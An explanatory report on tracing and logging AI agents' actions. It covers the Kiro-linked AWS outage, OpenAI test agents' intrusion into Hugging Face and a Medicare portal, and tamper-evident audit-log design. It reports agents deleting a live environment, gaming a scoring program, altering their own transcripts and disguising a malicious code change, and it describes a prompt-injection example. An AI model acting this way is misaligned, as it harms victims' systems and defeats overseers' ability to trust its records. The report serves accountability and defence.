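The recovery on Sunday solved most of this but could have created a new problem. By then, PocketOS's customers had been working with the old copy for a day or more, and the recovered database would not have contained what they had entered. The two databases could also have used the same number for different bookings. If the January copy ended at booking 8,000, a new booking made on Saturday would become number 8,001, but the recovered database would already have a booking 8,001 from January. Combining the tables would then fail or overwrite one of the bookings, so staff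 would have to renumber Saturday's bookings and update any payments that referred to the old numbers. Neither company has described how PocketOS merged its data. An owner who has to run on an old copy can make a later merge easier by starting new bookings at a much higher number, such as 1,000,000, so that they don't clash with any recovered records.

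## AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025: deciding who acted when an agent uses a person's permissions

Crane and Railway disagreed about tokens and backups, but both accepted that an agent had sent the request that deleted the volume. The Financial Times reported that an agent had also caused a December 2025 outage of Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon replied that AI was not to blame. Nobody reported any loss of customer data, so the dispute is about who acted and who was at fault.

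### Two accounts of the outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report of 19 February 2026, which cited four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment normally means the servers, settings and other resources that a service runs on. The service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon employees also described a second outage involving another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer.

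In a correction published the next day, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and wrote that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

| Question | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
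|---|---|---|
| What failed? | A system that customers use | Cost Explorer, in one of AWS's 39 regions |
| For how long? | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Was an AI tool involved? | Yes, Kiro | Yes, by coincidence |
| Did Kiro delete the environment? | Yes | No direct answer |
| Why could it happen? | The agent had the operator's permissions and needed no second person's approval | Somebody had misconfigured a role |
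| Was there a second outage? | Yes | Not at AWS |

Both sides agree that Cost Explorer failed, that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer had unusually wide permissions. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters. The deletion is less certain. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it.

Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The disagreement is therefore only about where in Amazon the second outage happened.

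The two sides also describe the size of the first outage differently. Amazon says it affected one region out of 39. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Cost Explorer went down across AWS's whole mainland China partition, a group of regions that AWS runs separately from the others. Amazon told The Decoder that the outage affected one of its two regions there. Both accounts could be right if one of those regions runs Cost Explorer for the other as well. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the outage, so it probably inconvenienced few people.

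Amazon's internal post-mortem could settle most of these questions, but according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the company never shared it publicly. Outsiders therefore have to choose between the account given by anonymous employees and the one given by Amazon, which sells Kiro. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) follows the employees' account and classes the outage as an AI malfunction. Its machine-written summary also refers to "unauthorized changes", but neither account supports the word "unauthorized", because the engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and AWS's systems accepted them.

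### One log entry in two versions

On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. An engineer logs in, takes on a role and receives temporary credentials. If an agent uses those credentials, AWS logs the agent's actions under the engineer's name. The Decoder reports that Amazon treated its AI tools this way, as an extension of the operator.

The log may also contain the name of the program that sent the request, which is a useful hint. But engineers and agents often use the same command-line program, and the sender can change the name.

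Suppose an engineer called Mei Chen asks an agent to repair a cost report that keeps failing, and the agent deletes the environment twelve minutes later. The table shows two invented versions of the log entry for that deletion.

| Field | Human identity only | With agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 December, 09:14:07 | 15 December, 09:14:07 |
| Action | Delete environment | Delete environment |
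| Resource | `cost-reports-live` | `cost-reports-live` |
| Role | `cost-operator` | `cost-operator` |
| Sender | Mei Chen | Agent `kiro-4471` |
| Acting for | Not recorded | Mei Chen |
| Request | Not recorded | "Fix the failing report job", 09:02 |
| Approval | Not recorded | Mei Chen at 09:02, for all commands in the session; no second person |

The first version would establish that the environment was deleted, which Amazon hasn't confirmed. It would also help an investigator test Amazon's explanation by comparing what `cost-operator` allowed on 15 December with what the company had meant to allow. But it wouldn't show whether Chen or the agent chose the deletion. Anyone who read only this entry would conclude that Chen did it, so every mistake by an agent would look like a user error.

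The second version would show that Chen asked for a repair, that the agent chose to delete the environment, and that she had approved all its commands in advance without seeing this one. The request matters as much as the agent's name because, if Chen had written "delete and recreate the environment", the agent would have been following her instruction, and "user error" would be a fair description.

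Neither version shows whether an engineer working by hand would have made the same choice. Rebuilding a broken environment from its configuration is a normal repair, and it can work well if the environment isn't serving customers.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, limit it to what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. The first version of the entry names Chen, so it meets the first condition, but it doesn't help with the other two. It doesn't record what she delegated, and she would have no evidence to contest the conclusion that she deleted the environment herself.

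A log can store a reference to the agent's trace instead of the whole request, which may be long or contain confidential details.

### How cloud platforms can mark an agent's actions

Cloud platforms can add the missing information in several ways, the simplest of which is a session name. When a program takes on an AWS role, it supplies a name for the session, and CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records that name next to the role. A company could have its agents use names such as `kiro-mchen`. But the program requesting the credentials chooses the name, so a badly configured agent may use the engineer's ordinary one. An administrator can write a rule that rejects sessions without the right name. AWS also has a separate source identity field, which stays the same if the session moves from one role to another, so an investigator can still find the person at the start of the chain.

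An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, defines delegated tokens that identify both the person and the program. The token's `sub` field names the person, and its `act` field names the program acting for them. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the new token can nest one `act` field inside another to record the chain of agents. Google Cloud's audit logs can similarly record an account that acts through another one. But if the service receiving a token copies only the `sub` field into its log, the log still names only the person.

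A company can also give the agent its own identity. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, gives agents their own entries in an organisation's directory, where administrators can see them, limit their permissions and switch them off. The log still needs to record who asked for each action, since an agent may work for fifty engineers in a day.

A separate identity can create a new problem if the service checks only the agent's permissions. Suppose Chen may restart the cost service but not delete it, while the agent may do both because it also works for administrators. Chen could then delete the service through the agent, perhaps without meaning to. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. To prevent this, the service should allow an action only if both the agent and the person have permission for it. Chen could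 then restart the service through the agent but not delete it.

None of these labels is reliable if the agent can reach other credentials. The PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file, and a log would have attributed its request to that token regardless of the identity the company had assigned the agent. The software that runs the agent should obtain the agent's credentials and keep the engineer's own login where the agent can't use it.

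### The missing second approval

Under a two-person rule, one engineer proposes a risky change and a second must approve it before it takes effect. The Decoder reports that AWS would normally have required this approval, but that the engineers in both incidents could make changes without it. Amazon's explanation was that the engineer in December had "broader permissions than expected".

Neither account explains exactly how the engineer's broad permissions bypassed the rule. Most likely, AWS enforced the rule on the usual route for changes, such as its deployment software, while the engineer's role allowed direct changes to the live system. Such a rule protects a system only if nobody has a role that can bypass it. TechTarget quotes Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare software company Veradigm, who was surprised that AWS engineers had such access at all and thought they shouldn't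 have it without peer review, whether or not they use AI.

Kiro also has an approval step. Amazon told The Decoder that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. Either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had changed the default, and Amazon hasn't said which. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests they had turned the requests off. Even with the requests on, they would have gone only to the engineer using Kiro, so they couldn't replace a second person's approval.

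After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training, according to The Decoder. If a colleague approves an hour of access, the agent can run any command during that hour, including one that neither person expected. Reviewing each command would cover the deletion itself but take more of the colleague's time. Amazon mentioned only "access" in its statement, so it may have chosen the weaker form of review.

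Reviewing individual commands may take less work than it seems, because agents often read far more than they change. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's Kiro team and leaves the decision to the engineer on call. By the team's own count, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, so a person would have to review at most 31 out of 1,000 calls. An agent making repairs would change more, but the company could still let it read freely and require approval only for changes.

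An approval record should contain the exact command, the resource, the names of both people, the time, and whether the agent then ran the approved command. In Grigorev's case, the command stayed the same while the state file behind it changed, so an approval of the words `terraform destroy` would have proved very little about what the reviewer had agreed to delete. The reviewer needs to approve the list of objects to be deleted, and the software should require a new approval if that list changes.

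Quinn doubts that Amazon will have enough reviewers, since it has been laying off thousands of employees. Reviewers under pressure may also approve changes without reading them. If the record shows that a reviewer approved a 400-line change after four seconds, the reviewer probably did not read it.

### Amazon's second correction

In March 2026 the Financial Times linked AI to another set of outages, on Amazon's retail site. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the 5 March outage lasted six hours, and an internal document for a meeting about the problems listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the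 meeting, and the Financial Times had seen both versions.

In its second correction, published on 11 March, Amazon wrote that AWS was not involved, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concluded that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact.

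An editor may have removed the reference because it was wrong, so the deletion doesn't prove that Amazon hid anything. But people write post-mortems after the event and can revise them to suit the company. A log written during the event is harder to change later if nobody involved has edit access.

A better cloud log would not have helped much with the wiki incident. The engineer made the change personally, so an entry naming only the engineer would have been correct. An investigator could discover the AI tool's advice only from a record of the engineer's conversation with it, ideally with the wiki page the tool had read and a link to the resulting change. Amazon must have had some evidence of this kind, or the engineer's own account, to explain the incident as it did.

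The two sides also disagreed about approvals. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays the Financial Times's report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing this requirement. But Canadian Occupational Safety describes internal documents for a 90-day "code safety reset" of about 335 important retail systems, with extra approvals and documentation for critical changes. Amazon's denial and the account of the documents could both be accurate if the extra approvals applied to all critical changes, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

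That rule would also be more practical, because a rule for AI-assisted changes works only if engineers declare their use of AI, and an engineer in a hurry has a reason not to. It is also unclear whether a rule for AI-assisted changes would cover the wiki incident, in which a person made the change on an AI tool's advice.

### Testing "user error, not AI error"

Amazon told the Financial Times that the outage was "user error, not AI error", but both can contribute to the same outage. Assuming that Kiro did delete the environment, its choice and the role's permissions were both causes. AWS would have refused the deletion if the role had been narrower, and the wide role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair.

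Amazon correctly argues that a manual action could have caused the same outage, since the role's permissions would have let a person delete the environment. But an engineer who knew that customers were using the system might well have hesitated to delete it.

Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test this, the company would have to compare the share of agents' changes that cause outages with the share of people's changes that do. If its cloud logs record agents under engineers' names, it can't tell the two groups apart from those logs alone. It could separate them using Kiro's own records, but it hasn't published a comparison, so the lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has measured the difference.

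"User error" is also an odd description of a misconfigured role. In large companies, administrators usually decide what each role permits, and engineers use the roles they're given. Amazon hasn't said who configured this one. If an administrator did, the engineer's mistake was at most to give an agent access to a role with more permissions than anyone realised. Engadget reports that Amazon's managers had set a target for 80% of employees to use Kiro every week, so the company had encouraged engineers to use the agent before it required peer review for production access.

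It still makes sense to look at the permissions first, because Amazon can correct a role in minutes and check that the correction works, while nobody can guarantee that a model will never again delete something it shouldn't. A narrower role also protects against tired engineers and faulty scripts. Amazon's answer is sound advice on what to repair but a weak account of who was responsible. Amazon employed the engineer, ran the access system and made the agent, so it was responsible for the outage whichever of them failed.

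The distinction matters more to other companies that use Kiro. If an agent deletes a customer's live system through a misconfigured role, calling it "user error" blames the customer, while calling it "AI error" might give the customer a claim against Amazon, depending on the contract and the law. A customer whose log names only its own engineer would struggle to show that the agent chose the deletion.

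## OpenAI's agents on other organisations' systems, 2026: how long tracing took

After the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon could check both its cloud logs and Kiro's records, but when an agent acts on another organisation's system, the system's owner has one set of records and the agent's developer has the other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week after it ended. In June, an OpenAI agent had reportedly accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of it.

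### The dates

| Event in 2026 | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Affected party noticed | Probably by 13 July | Unclear |
| Affected party went public | 16 July | Unclear |
| OpenAI traced or learned of it | 20 July | August, day unclear |
| OpenAI told the affected party | 20 July | 10 September |
| OpenAI told the public | 21 July | Unclear |
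| Technical reports | 26 August | Not covered in OpenAI's report of 26 August |

OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates of the Hugging Face incident, but not the date of detection. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July, so it had probably noticed the attack by then.

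The Medicare dates are less certain. OpenAI reportedly learned of the 18 June access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention the portal, and its list of key events has no entry for 18 June.

The delay looks very different depending on which day in August OpenAI learned of the access, and that day is missing. If it was 1 August, OpenAI took 44 days to find out and another 40 to tell the government. If it was 31 August, it took 74 days to find out and another 10 to tell the government. OpenAI may have spent some of that time confirming what the agent did, but a company can send a short warning before it finishes investigating, and laws with fixed notice periods often require one.

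### How the two companies found the match

By 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and knew that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but not which model the agents used. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI.

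On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

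OpenAI needed only about a day after its alert to find the connection. Most of the delay came before that, when nobody at OpenAI was looking for an attack on another company. On 27 June an earlier alert led staff to agents that were using an internal server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to that server. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

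OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after learning what to look for.

The match was partly luck, since it came out of a routine request to cancel some credentials. Companies could look for such matches deliberately. Hugging Face could have computed a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of each stolen credential and sent the hashes to the large AI developers on 13 July. Each developer could then have hashed the credentials in its agents' traces and looked for identical values. Sharing the hashes wouldn't reveal the credentials, because nobody can work back from a hash to a long random string. But this method would require every developer to keep searchable traces of its internal tests, and it would find nothing if an agent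 had stolen no credentials.

### What each side could see

A victim's log normally contains the time of each request, the address it came from, the credential used and what was requested. In July the address was often little help in identifying the attacker, because many requests reached Hugging Face through other companies' services. Some of the credentials belonged to Hugging Face users who had accidentally exposed them online, so a log entry could identify a user who had nothing to do with the attack.

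OpenAI had the agents' traces, but it had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. To find the relevant traces, its staff needed something to search for, such as a stolen credential. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, knew which credentials had been stolen.

Hugging Face eventually obtained some of the agents' own records. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company as saying it reconstructed the attack from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. It recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. A victim without such logs would have to rely on its own servers' records.

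Reading that many actions by hand would have taken days. Hugging Face used AI agents to do it in hours. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company.

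Even a detailed list of an agent's actions may not explain why it took them. Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked in order to trick it. Many of the agents already believed their tasks had no valid answer. A request for a private file of test data fits both explanations, so Hugging Face could hardly have told which was right. OpenAI also had the agents' reasoning, but its report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

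### What METR received

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked there for a total of six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI gave the researchers a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Agents had often split a file into hundreds or thousands of entries, so the researchers had to reassemble them. They recovered more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, and estimated that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

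The board contained the agents' messages to each other, but not a record of what they had done or why. For that, the researchers needed the agents' traces, which they call transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 80, then about 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the attack. To find out how much was missing, the researchers took a random sample of messages and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

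For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and the probable writer of another six. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That slightly overstates what a sample of this size can show, because one miss in 100 is also compatible with the transcripts missing the agents behind almost 5% of the activity. The test was still well worth doing, because without it the researchers might have unknowingly described the attack from less than a third of the evidence.

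The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI had approximate start and end times for each run, and said it could not reconstruct the rest in the time available. The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, they would place step 110 at 14:05.

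They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the method is less accurate in the long gaps between clusters. A victim trying to match one request on its server to one agent's action could easily pick the wrong action in such a gap. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by storing the time of every tool call with the transcript.

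### What the investigators could not establish

Most transcripts had gaps, partly because some agents' environments had been reset and the latest records lost. The researchers believe they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Their copy of the board did not include information that some agents had exchanged elsewhere.

Some of the surviving records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had altered how a tool call or its result appeared. The cases the researchers found were all small, obvious tests, and no agent was found to have rewritten earlier parts of its transcript, but the researchers could not rule out subtler changes. They also could not rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages on the board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained wide control over the systems that stored it.

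A further weakness is that the researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, its analysis did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding title. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using a different company's model for part of the work would have given them a useful comparison.

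OpenAI also decided which period the researchers could investigate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), this was 7 to 13 July. The researchers give 26 June to 13 July, but write that nearly all their data came from the later dates. Both periods exclude the Medicare access of 18 June, so METR's work could not have revealed it. The effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

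METR had called for independent investigations of such incidents on 28 July, the day before it agreed this one with OpenAI. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, while a narrower first one could establish the basic facts sooner. The victim most urgently needs to know which systems the agents reached, and the developer should pass that on without waiting for an explanation of the models' behaviour.

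### Identifiers that outsiders can read

Hugging Face would have saved a week if its logs had named the developer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes something similar. Each running instance of an AI system, such as one conversation or one agent run, would have an identifier that the people or services dealing with it could use to look up relevant information. An investigator could find out whom to contact, for instance, or who can shut the system down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) places identifiers within a wider set of shared systems, including ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person or company, to report incidents and to reverse an agent's actions.

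Suppose a developer's software attaches the identifier `agent-5831` to every request that one agent sends, and signs it with a secret key. The receiving service checks the signature against the developer's public key and saves the identifier in its log. If the agent uploads something harmful, the service's staff send the identifier to the developer, who finds the trace and stops the agent. The staff never see the trace and don't need to know who started the run.

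The signature prevents an agent from using another agent's identifier or inventing its own. METR's investigation showed that names agents choose for themselves are much less useful. Two of the most important agents on the message board used names beginning with "PHASEONE". The researchers first thought this meant a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

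However, identifiers would probably not have worked in July. If OpenAI's software had added them where requests normally leave its network, requests that left by another route would have had none. The other companies' services might also have removed identifiers from the requests they passed on to Hugging Face. Identifiers are better suited to tracing mistakes an agent makes over its normal connection, such as a purchasing agent ordering 400 chairs instead of four. Such mistakes are likely to be far more common than break-ins, so the proposal is still useful.

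Privacy is a serious objection to having a person's agent always use the same identifier, because a clinic, a divorce lawyer and a bank could compare their logs and discover that they have the same client. The developer can prevent this by issuing a new identifier for each service or session and keeping the list that connects them. Outsiders then can't link the visits, but they also can't see that one agent has caused trouble at ten services. The list is also a detailed record of what people use their agents for, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand.

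The developer would want to delete that list early to protect its users, but victims may need it for a long time. If it deleted the entries after 30 days, nobody could use an identifier to trace an access that came to light after 84 days, as the one in the Medicare case did. A developer could keep the entries for a year and require a documented incident report before anyone looks up an entry.

The other main objection is that many agents would carry no identifier. Anyone can use an open-weight model without signing anything, because its developer has published the files needed to run it. On 16 July, Hugging Face thought its attacker might be using such a model. Services could require an identifier for risky actions, such as uploading a dataset that their servers will process automatically. But many honest customers use ordinary scripts for the same actions, and an agent with a stolen password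 can pass for a person. A strict rule would also give a lot of power to whoever issues the identifiers, because a small developer whose identifiers the large services refused could no longer offer a working agent.

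## Agent Flight Recorder: what a log should record and how tampering is detected

The transcripts that OpenAI gave its investigators lacked the times of individual actions, and nobody could rule out that agents had edited the message board. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype log meant to solve both problems. It stores each action in a fixed format and links the records cryptographically, so that an outsider can check whether anyone has changed them.

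### The contents of a record

Surapani and colleagues list what a log should contain for each tool call, and Agent Flight Recorder has its own list. The table compares the two lists.

| What to record | Surapani and colleagues | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Yes | No field of its own |
| Identity and authority | The whole chain from the user, with time limits | The agent that delegated the task, and what it allowed |
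| Tool inputs | Yes, without sensitive values | The call the model proposed and the command that ran |
| Tool outputs | Yes | Yes, with any change to the resource |
| Policy decision | Yes | Yes, with the policy's version |
| Human approval | Its status | The approver, the time and the text they saw |
| Earlier state of the resource | No | Only as part of a before-and-after comparison |
| Links between steps | Yes | Yes, with hashes of the documents the agent used |
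| Software versions | No | Yes |

The main gap in Agent Flight Recorder is that the prototype doesn't record the user's instruction. Its "intent" field contains the tool call that the model proposed. This leaves it unclear whose choice the action was, as in the Cost Explorer dispute.

Recording the proposed call and the executed command separately is a good idea, because a tool can change a command before running it, for example by filling in a default server address. The arguments matter as much as the command's name. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to record the requested action but not its arguments. A log that met only this minimum could show that an agent had deleted a database but not which one.

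Neither list explicitly includes enough of the earlier state to undo a change. The record itself can hold an old price, but a deleted database is too large, so the record should identify a snapshot of it instead.

Suppose Ana Ruiz, who works for an online bookshop, asks an agent to remove unused test databases. The agent deletes `shop-old`, which the accounts department still needs. A complete record of the deletion could look like this:

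| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and time | Run 0912, record 2; 3 March, 14:30:07 |
| Instruction | Ana Ruiz, 14:02: "Remove the test databases we don't use any more" |
| Identity and authority | Agent `tidy-07`, acting for Ana Ruiz; may delete any database until 15:00 |
| Proposed call | `delete_database`, name `shop-old` |
| Policy decision | Rule 14, version 3: a second person must approve deletions |
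| Approval | Ben Okafor, 14:29; his screen showed the database's name but not its environment |
| Command executed | Delete database `db-5512` in production |
| Result | Success |
| Earlier state | 412,000 rows; snapshot `snap-881` in the backup account, taken at 14:28 |
| Previous step | Record 1: the list of databases, with its hash |
| Software | Agent 4.2, database tool 1.8 |

From this record, staff can see that Ruiz asked for test databases but the agent chose a production one. They can also see that Okafor approved a name that sounded unused, on a screen that left out the most important fact. They know which snapshot to restore, and that the agent's permission should not have covered every database.

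A log should include refused calls too. Surapani and colleagues describe an invented case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains text telling the agent to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and send the email, but an independent check refuses both calls. The log records the rule that applied and the content that influenced the request, so the user can see what happened and overrule the decision if it was wrong.

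Many companies don't yet record even who was responsible for an agent's actions. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which sells identity software. Only 28% of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

People disagree about whether to log the model's written reasoning. Some guidance for developers recommends logging it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. These are fair reasons, but METR's investigators needed the agents' reasoning to work out the purpose of the attack on Hugging Face. A company could keep the reasoning in a separate file with stricter access and store only that file's hash in the main log.

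### OpenTelemetry, and decisions made before the run

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for software traces. It represents each step as a span, with a start time, an end time and a link to the step that led to it. By late 2025, its conventions for generative AI covered model calls, agent runs and tool executions, with standard names for details such as the model, agent, conversation, tool and amount of text processed. Recording prompts, tool arguments and results was optional because they may contain private data. The conventions were still in development and had no standard fields for a person's approval, a policy decision or the earlier state of a resource.

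A company can add those fields itself. It should also check whether its tracing software keeps every run, since many systems store only a sample to save space. A sample is enough to find slow steps but may not include the run that deleted a database. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that such tools are built for operators who want to find their own bugs, so nothing in them stops a dishonest operator from rewriting the log.

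Some of the decisions that lead to a deletion happen before the agent runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers a model's whole life, from training data to deployment and later incidents. The log records approvals and waivers (permissions to skip a normal safeguard) alongside technical events. After the bookshop's deletion, such a log could show who released version 4.2 of the agent and who allowed it to work in production. It would not necessarily contain the deletion command, so the bookshop would also want a log of the agent's actions. Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to demonstrate the idea but published no measurements of its speed or ability to detect tampering.

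### How a hash chain reveals a change

A log that staff can quietly edit is weak evidence in a dispute. A hash chain makes edits visible by storing a hash with each record, calculated from the record and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Real systems often use SHA-256 for H. It produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

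Suppose each record has a number, and a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record's number, and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 0. The bookshop's run has four records, and somebody later changes the second to name `shop-test` instead of `shop-old`, which changes its number from 40 to 41.

| Record | Original number | Stored hash | Number after the edit | Recalculated hash |
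|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the databases | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Delete `shop-old` | 40 | 24 | 41 | 25 |
| 3. List the databases again | 25 | 93 | 25 | 00 |
| 4. Report to Ruiz | 63 | 14 | 63 | 63 |

The second hash was originally 7 × 12 + 40 = 124, which gives 24. After the edit, the sum is 125, which gives 25. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that 25 doesn't match the stored 24. The later hashes don't match either, although nobody edited those records.

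But someone who can edit the records can usually edit the hashes too. If they replace the stored values with 25, 00 and 63, the whole chain is consistent again. The auditor can detect this only by comparing the last hash with a copy of the original, 14, kept somewhere the editor couldn't reach.

Deleting records from the end is even easier. If somebody deletes record 4, the log ends with record 3 and its hash, 93, and every remaining hash is still correct. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but it can't show this without a copy of the last hash or the number of records kept outside the log. A copy of the last hash is short, and it is enough to detect changes to any record up to that point because the hash depends on all of them.

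### Forward integrity and Merkle proofs

Records written since the last outside copy are still vulnerable. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described forward integrity, a property that protects records written before a break-in even if the intruder takes over the machine. It relies on secret keys that change over time.

The logging program and the auditor start with a shared secret key. The program uses it to calculate an authentication code for each record, which nobody can forge without the key. Every hour, the program calculates a new key from the old one with a function that is impractical to reverse, then erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in at 14:30 finds the key for 14:00 to 15:00 and can forge records from 14:00 onward, but can't calculate the earlier keys needed to forge older records. The auditor still has the first key, so they can calculate all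 the later ones and check the whole log.

The intruder could still delete old records. To make deletions detectable, the program can end each hour by logging a count of that hour's records, protected by that hour's key. The method fails if a copy of an old key survives, for example in a backup of the logging machine.

To check a single record against the latest hash in a hash chain, an auditor needs every later record. For the first of a million 512-byte records, that is about 512 megabytes of data, much of which may be confidential.

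A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the bookshop's four records, the program first hashes each record. It then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and hashes those two results into a single value called the root. To prove that record 2 belongs to the tree, the bookshop supplies that record, the hash of record 1, and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 2, hashes the result together with the hash of record 1, hashes that together with the combined hash of records 3 and 4, and checks whether the final value matches the root.

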